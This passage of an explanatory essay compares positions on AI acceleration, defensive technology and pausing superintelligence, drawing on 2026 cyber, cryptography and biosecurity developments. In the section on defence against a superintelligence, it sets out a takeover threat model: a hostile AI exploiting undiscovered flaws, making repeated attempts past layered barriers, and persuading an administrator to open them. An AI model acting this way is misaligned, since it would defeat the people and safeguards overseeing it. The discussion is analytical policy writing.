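Nielsen gives the Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Their makers captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profits. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) that early production capacity was worth more than $5,800 per course of vaccine to the world. Companies charged between $6 and $40 per course, and price is the main thing a company considers when deciding how many factories to build.

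Nielsen complains that d/acc doesn't explain how to make safety more profitable. Quadratic funding and liability are partial answers. So is an advance market commitment, in which buyers promise to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. These commitments work well when buyers can describe what they want. A contract for "aligned superintelligence" would be much harder to write, because nobody yet knows how to test whether a supplier has delivered it.

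Protective technology can stay underfunded even after a disaster. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin says that interest in Covid collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that work on better vaccines and cleaner indoor air then stalled. He thinks many useful protections would need no coercion and at most about $5 billion of government money. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses in their computer systems.

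### Cybersecurity: faster attacks and cheaper proofs

In cybersecurity, defenders benefited first. Software makers issued fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, and in September officials had still not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

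Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining cheap open models, or access from illicit resellers, with software that runs AI agents. Developers had designed that software for "red teaming", in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. This is a clear case of dual use, and it was hard to avoid because defenders need realistic attacks to practise on.

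The agents worked faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than human attackers, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' advantage therefore came mostly from organisations failing to use existing protections, as in the last column of the table, rather than from flaws unknown to defenders. The agents were also noisy enough to detect easily, though the NCSC warns that later ones may not be.

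Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. His first reason, as summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), is that getting into the system shows an attacking agent that it has succeeded, while a defending agent often has no such signal. A mistaken repair can also shut down the business the defending agent is meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each risky step, which slows the defence. The British government is building Cyber Shield, a defence system that will use AI agents, but Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to let such agents act safely on their own.

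The best evidence that defenders can keep ahead comes from formal verification, in which someone writes down an exact property of a program and proves that the program has it. A proof covers every input within its scope, while ordinary tests try only some. Verification used to be extremely slow. For example, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

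People do not have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a small program checks each step. If the AI invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. A proof can also rule out a whole class of flaws, so defenders do not need to find them one by one.

The proofs are narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 chosen entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. They rule out crashes and memory errors, but a program could pass and still give private data to anyone who asked, unless the property to be proved included a rule against it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small, widely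 used programs and also funding quicker measures that work on larger ones.

Proofs also don't protect against a password left in a public file, which is closer to what attackers have been exploiting. Software may well become much safer eventually, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests. Until then, most organisations have more to gain from basic precautions than from better proofs. They may have little time to take those precautions. On 1 December the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

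### Cryptography: who should know about a weakness?

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Large quantum computers could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so governments have been moving to new systems. Several rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reported that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The work it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but far more slowly than an exponential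 such as 2^*n*. For example, if *n* is 1,024, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2^*n* is about 10³⁰⁸.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises people to keep moving to the new systems. Anthropic's research thus brought a possible attack closer, but defenders also learned from it which designs to watch before most of the world depended on them.

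Anthropic and OpenAI have been more secretive about other discoveries, which concern encryption already in use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said they had informed the American government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, but they did not announce a pause in their statement.

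Secrecy is useful if it lasts long enough for people to replace the weak systems. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), publishing a discovery matters less if attackers would probably have found it anyway, and defensive fixes help less if they are hard to distribute. A rival's model might find the same weaknesses in encryption within months, but replacing that encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes years. Someone can also record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists, and later repairs won't protect those messages.

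The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a strong argument for continuing to look for weaknesses but a much weaker one for publishing the details, since researchers can often tell defenders what to replace without telling them how to break it.

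### Biology: one reassuring trial and its limits

A weakness in software can in principle be repaired everywhere within days, but protecting people's bodies takes longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) therefore warns that a lead in AI may not be enough to protect people from biological threats. Even a very capable AI model might struggle to find a cure for a toxic substance that someone had designed with a weaker model.

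The best experiment so far on how much AI helps beginners is fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

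AI may still have helped people in the trial. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). So few people finished the whole set of tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main result.

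It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date. Even then, AI was much better at answering written questions than at helping novices. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, found that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of difficult practical questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Much of the gap may exist because hands-on skill is hard to learn from a screen.

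Developers' later assessments are more worrying. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats that model as having reached its lower threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. These are judgements about what a model might enable, so they are weaker evidence than a trial, but they concern current models.

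The air filters and mask routine that Buterin recommends would have to work much better against a more contagious virus. In his interview, he imagines a plague in which each infected person would normally infect 18 others. If filters halved the spread and 60% of people followed the routine, as in the earlier example, each case would still lead to 18 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.6 more. To end the outbreak, people would have to prevent more than 94% of infections, perhaps with filters that stop 80% of the spread and a routine that 80% of people follow.

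Early detection would help, and Buterin thinks good public monitoring might have caught Covid a month sooner. If cases double every three days, a month's warning lets people respond when there are about a thousand times fewer cases. The technology for such monitoring largely exists, so in biology a lack of money and effort may matter more than a lack of inventions.

### Could any defence hold against a superintelligence?

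So far, the attackers have been people, or AI systems that people can still stop. A hostile superintelligence might do things that defenders had never considered. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compare the contest to playing chess against the best computer program. A human player cannot predict the program's moves but can safely predict that it will win.

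Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why extra spending might not help. In the model, defenders eventually win by covering every point of attack, which requires finding them all. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and people can discover only 900, however long they search. A superintelligence that could find the other 100 would always be able to use them.

Adding layers of defence has a similar limit. If an attack has to get past five independent barriers and each stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But a superintelligence might make 100,000 attempts, which would give it about a 63% chance of at least one success. It might also persuade an administrator to open all five at once, which would mean the barriers were not independent.

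The chess comparison has a weakness, because the two sides in chess start with equal pieces. A new superintelligence might start with very little, while people would control the factories, armies and power stations, and even a brilliant chess player can lose after giving up enough pieces. Nielsen points out that computers are vastly better than people at chess but show no sign of taking over the world championship. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, capability is not the same as power. Defensive technology could help people keep their advantage by making it harder for an AI system to acquire computers, money or laboratories. It would help less if companies and governments handed over those resources voluntarily.

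Mathematical proof also limits what intelligence can do. If a program cannot crash on a certain input, no attacker, however clever, can crash it with that input. But a proof about a program assumes that the chip behaves like the mathematical model and that nobody with legitimate access does something foolish. Most encryption offers a weaker guarantee, because it depends on problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be. The new lattice attack is a reminder that a more capable mathematician, human or artificial, can overturn such beliefs.

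Another proposal is to use AI systems to defend people against other AI systems, so that no single one can dominate. Buterin doubts this balance would last. He has found it difficult to keep power spread out even within Ethereum, and he thinks the strongest AI could improve itself and increase its lead over the rest. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin writes that once AI is more powerful than people, "there is no force that can push things back into balance". Nielsen is also very sceptical, since a few winners often take most of an information market. The defending systems might also have the same hidden faults as the attacker if developers had trained them the same way.

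Buterin would therefore combine defence with a soft pause and, in the long run, a merger of people and AI. This is a reasonable answer if AI improves gradually. If better defences meant that an AI system needed two more years of progress before it could take over, people would have two more years to learn how to align it. But if AI made the same progress in a few weeks, those defences would give people almost no extra time.

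Nielsen also doubts the long-term plan to merge with AI. He argues that technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. For example, anyone is allowed to rewrite an open-source web browser, but hardly anyone has the skill or time. Superintelligence might do it for them, but he thinks that describing exactly what one wants is also a rare skill. People who depended on AI to think could therefore survive but have little say over their future.

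His main objection to d/acc is that it offers no way to avoid discovering recipes for ruin. He considers the programme very sensible if no such recipes exist. But if some do, he thinks the only workable policy may be to remain ignorant of them, which might require not building a superintelligence that could discover them.

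## How do precautionary positions differ from selective acceleration?

Nielsen's idea that people may have to forgo some discoveries is close to the precautionary view that people should hold superintelligence back until someone has shown that it is safe enough. Philosophers and environmental lawyers worked out precautionary rules, and the main objections to them, before many people worried about AI.

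### Weak and strong precaution

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle, agreeing that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Few people would reject this, since anyone who buys fire insurance acts without being certain of a fire. Jones applies the same reasoning when he recommends spending on AI safety although nobody knows the size of the risk. But the weak version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and governments still have to decide which measures are worth their cost.

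In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the precautionary principle. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Drug companies already have to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Suleyman applies the same rule to AI when he asks developers to prove that they can contain what they build.

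The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that bears it then loses. Nobody can currently prove that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be deadly, so the choice of what to do by default matters a great deal.

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended caution as the default in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are very high, people should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. Evolution moves in small steps, so its mistakes are tolerable, whereas technology takes huge steps. A technology also gains momentum once people depend on it, so they are freest to change course at the start. Jonas thought that a gambler may stake his own money, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity. Because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest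 evil, he allowed a leader to risk everything to save a nation from destruction, but not to make it better off.

Bostrom could try to claim Jonas's exception, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. But the two disagree about whether the patient is the individual or humanity. Humanity is not dying, and a failed operation would kill it along with the individuals who are. Jonas would therefore reject Königs's 80/20 gamble, however wonderful the good result might be.

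### Can precaution forbid everything?

Jonas's rule is weak because someone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any choice. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this his main objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Slow drug approval, for example, can cause deaths as well as prevent them, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A rule against every option that might do serious harm would forbid both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually the vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

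The objection applies to AI too, because if AI could cure diseases, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Sunstein still proposes a narrower precautionary rule for cases where the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Under this rule, people would compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that the precaution is not itself catastrophic.

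The worst outcome of launching superintelligence today is extinction. If we consider only the lost cures, the worst outcome of waiting ten years is that about 7.5% of the people now alive die when AI could have saved them. That is dreadful but far less bad than extinction, so this rule favours waiting. A twenty-year wait would raise the figure to about 15%, which is Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, so the proviso starts to matter. Belrose and Pope would object to applying Sunstein's rule at all, because it is meant for risks that nobody can estimate and they have estimated this one.

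In 2004 the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the opposite default, which he called the proactionary principle. He holds that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict it must justify doing so. They must rely on science instead of popular fear, count the benefits people would lose, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

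| Rule | What to do when the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Take protective measures if they are worth their cost |
| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | Hold the activity back |
| Sunstein's rule for catastrophes | Avoid the worst outcome, unless doing so is itself catastrophic |
| Proactionary principle (More) | Let the activity go ahead |

More's principle is less extreme than unconditional techno-optimism. Someone who accepted it and was convinced of a 20% risk of extinction would have to support a severe restriction, because the harm would be likely and enormous.

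### From relinquishment to an international halt

The best-known early case for giving up dangerous technologies is *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 *Wired* article by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because building them might take only knowledge, without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons need. He called for "relinquishment", meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections to enforce it and scientists to swear an oath to refuse dangerous work.

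Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to merge with AI, asked whether society should tell cancer patients that it was cancelling bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. This is a strong objection to giving up a whole field. Without genetic engineering, there would have been no mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. But Kurzweil accepted that people should give up particular dangerous capabilities, which is close to selective acceleration. The legal scholar John McGinnis took a similar position in 2010. He argued that bans on advanced AI would fail because it has so many uses and is easy to hide, and that governments should instead help friendly AI advance faster than other kinds.

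Yudkowsky and Soares think that no such head start would be enough. They accept the whole argument for AI takeover and stress that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing their inner workings. Their position is a prediction more than an appeal to precaution, because anyone who believes that present methods would almost certainly kill everyone should want to stop, whoever bears the burden of proof. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI argues instead from our lack of knowledge. She told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the most basic case for a pause is that "we don't know what we're doing".

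Yudkowsky and Soares want a strict halt. They suggest that international monitors supervise anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they want governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort.

The reason for the ban on publishing is that a halt that restricts only hardware becomes harder to enforce every year as methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the number of chips needed for a given result every eight months. After ten years, the number would have halved 15 times, a reduction by a factor of 32,768, and a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about three. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips in it, but they could hardly find three chips.

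### Are these people pessimists about technology?

Most leading advocates of a halt have been technology enthusiasts. Joy went on to invest in clean energy. Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, but changed his mind after concluding that making it safe was much harder than he had thought. He and Soares still favour speeding up research into making people more intelligent so that it succeeds before superintelligence arrives, in the hope that such people could solve alignment.

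The same combination appears in an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories say that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but they call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". They include Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

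By the definitions used so far, the signatories could all be conditional techno-optimists. Their position is precautionary because it would allow nobody to proceed until both conditions hold. Amodei also names conditions, but he would keep building while people try to meet them. The statement leaves some hard questions open, including how many scientists may disagree before a consensus stops being broad.

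Critics doubt that people can keep treating AI as a single exception. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI may eventually drive nearly all economic growth, in which case stopping AI "really would be like halting technology itself". A commenter replies that even if AI became no more intelligent after 2027, people would keep finding new uses for it, such as in robotics, and growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year. If so, techno-optimists would have a lot to look forward to during a pause. The reply is weaker against a halt lasting generations, because the new uses would eventually run out.

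### Pausing, pacing and the disputes of 2026

Demonstrations for a pause grew in early 2026, and in March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics" and its advocates Luddites. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that the Luddite label is name-calling that Leicht never backs up. The label does suit the data centre bill better than it suits the October statement. A ban on new data centres would hold back medical AI and software verification along with superintelligence, while developers could still use existing data centres for a dangerous training run.

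Some wealthy technologists want to go further. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who once called for a "middle path" on AI, now wants to "shut down all the data centers", according to KQED's *SF Billionaire Chris Larsen on AI* (2026).

In September, leaders at AI companies joined the argument. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Six days later Amodei, who in January had rejected even a substantial slowdown, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He now wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind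 publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had already dissented.

Pacing resembles Nielsen's coceleration because its purpose is to keep safety from falling behind capability. Even some accelerationists can support it. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarizes the reasoning as "smooth AI is fast AI". In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing itself.

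Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would have to be international. The project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the project would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing. This makes the project less precautionary than Yudkowsky and Soares, who see no safe way to win such a race.

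Supporters of a pause also disagree about when to begin it. Some want to wait until AI reaches human level, because they think the great danger begins only after that and because such systems could help with safety research. Bostrom similarly advises hurrying to the harbour and then berthing slowly. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, accepts that an immediate pause would be hard but thinks a later one would be harder. That seems likely, since AI that could do most people's work would be worth far more than today's AI to the companies and armies that had to switch it off.

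Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends a pause by a single company. Scott Alexander had criticised unilateral stopping, arguing that careful people would leave the race. In Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the company instead stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. This is selective acceleration inside one firm, and it gives up some of the company's lead, but much less than dismissing the staff would.

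### The case against a pause

Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, has become one of the most active opponents of a pause. Its podcast has an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", with Eddy Lazzarin and Theo Jaffee, and also carried the debate between Buterin and Verdon, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). In *Ben Horowitz*, the notes to another episode, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026) recall Horowitz telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. This is a poor objection to limits on training runs, which need buildings full of chips and as much electricity as a city. It would be a good objection to a law against publishing equations, and part of what Yudkowsky and Soares want comes close to such a law.

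The more serious argument from a16z, in *The Precautionary Empire*, is that campaigns for oversight often help entrench "the incumbents already in power". This revives Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers. The September proposals prompted the same worry among people with no stake in a16z. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) writes that the proposal may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to those laboratories.

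Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, their smaller rivals get a chance to catch up. If everyone has to stop where they are, or if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, the leaders keep their position. A law could reduce the problem by restricting only the largest training runs. The suspicion of motives also applies to a16z. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) describes how the firm successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws while investing in companies that such laws might restrain.

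In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, as More would. She doubts that a global pause could achieve its aims, and argues that if it could, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which is itself an existential risk. This is the most acute form of Sunstein's objection, because the precaution could cause a catastrophe as lasting as the one it was meant to prevent.

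How much this matters depends on the size of the risk from AI. Suppose that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction and that enforcing a pause adds a 5% chance of tyranny, which is as bad as a 2.5% chance of extinction. A pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% is still clearly worthwhile, but one that cuts it from 2% to 1% does more harm than good. Belrose's argument therefore depends heavily on her low estimate of the danger from AI.

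The 5% is also open to dispute. Inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without becoming a world government, and few factories make advanced AI chips. But as training needs fewer chips, inspectors would have to check ever smaller buildings, so the fear of a world government becomes more reasonable the longer a halt lasts. Buterin's soft pause would avoid some of the danger because it is short and applies to everyone equally. Continuing at full speed could also produce a tyranny if one company or government got far enough ahead.

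Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, worried that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he divides past moratoriums into those that were soon lifted, such as scientists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, such as the bans on human cloning. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) adds that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

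Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear that a pause on AI would become permanent baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. Barnett's own later argument from inevitability supports her view, since it implies that a pause would end as the recombinant DNA moratorium did. He could still reply that a fifty-year pause is effectively permanent for most people now alive.

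### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Both the advocates of a pause and some of their opponents appeal to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the concept itself depends on values that few people hold. They call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs behind it:

- Transhumanism holds that enhanced or artificial beings could have far better lives than ours.
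- Total utilitarianism holds that people should create as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy beings into existence.
- Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people should put the distant future first.

Under Bostrom's later definition, humanity also suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They add that the field is close to a few elite universities and depends heavily on very rich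 donors.

Cremer and Kemp argue that it is dangerous for a small group to act for all of humanity on values that most people do not share, though they concede that such values may be correct. They warn of "response risk", meaning that policies recommended to prevent a catastrophe may themselves do great harm. Belrose's global enforcer and Bostrom's scenario of universal surveillance would both be examples.

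The criticism is strongest against wolajacy's claim that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and against Bostrom's 2003 argument from trillions of potential lives. It barely weakens the ordinary case for caution, because a 1% risk of killing everyone now alive means 83 million expected deaths, and people can object to that without being transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp themselves want scholars to study extinction separately from theories about the ideal future.

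They also want a much wider public to decide which risks are worth taking. The October statement partly meets this demand by requiring public support, but a poll would not be the informed deliberation they have in mind.

### Four decisions

The camps differ more over particular choices than over technology in general. The table applies each camp's principles to four such choices. People within a camp would not all agree, especially about whether a company should publish a frontier model's weights.

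| Decision | Unconditional | Conditional | Selective | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new vaccine platform | Approve it fast and let patients choose, because delay costs lives | Approve it once good trials and competent regulators support it | Subsidise it and build factories early, because it protects people and is hard to misuse | Approve it after trials, because doctors can stop using it if it does harm |
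| An AI that finds software flaws | Sell it to everyone, because competition will produce defences | Release it when safeguards against misuse work | Give it to defenders first and pay for repairs | Restrict it to defenders until they can repair flaws faster than attackers use them |
| Release of a frontier model's weights | Allow it, because open models spread innovation | Allow it if tests show little help with weapons | Divided, because openness spreads power but also helps attackers | Refuse it, because nobody can recall the weights |
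| A training run aimed at superintelligence | Start now, because the benefits are enormous or a rival will do it anyway | Go ahead only as fast as safety work can keep up, or stop if control fails | Delay it while people build defences and improve alignment | Prohibit it until there is strong evidence of safety and public consent |

a16z is close to the unconditional position on publishing model weights. In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), its partners complain that people wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk. The comparison is poor for most published models, which do nothing as destructive as a bomb. But published weights, like published weapon designs, cannot be recalled, and that permanence worries precautionary thinkers.

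Selective acceleration and precaution agree in two of the four rows. Both camps would give the flaw-finding AI to defenders first, and neither would start the superintelligence run today. They also agree that governments should treat different technologies differently, and that people should use any delay to build protection. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes between the ability to develop AI safely, the ability to judge the risk, and the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it. Selective acceleration relies mainly on improving the first and precaution on improving the last, but each achieves little without the other, which helps explain why the two positions overlap.

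They would disagree later. Suppose that by 2036 buildings filter their air, most important software has proofs of security, and alignment methods have passed every test researchers can devise, but many scientists still doubt the methods would work on a superintelligence. A selective accelerationist could reasonably decide that protection was far enough ahead and let the training run begin, especially if further delay would require permanent inspections. The signatories of the October statement would have to support keeping the prohibition, because scientists had not reached a consensus.
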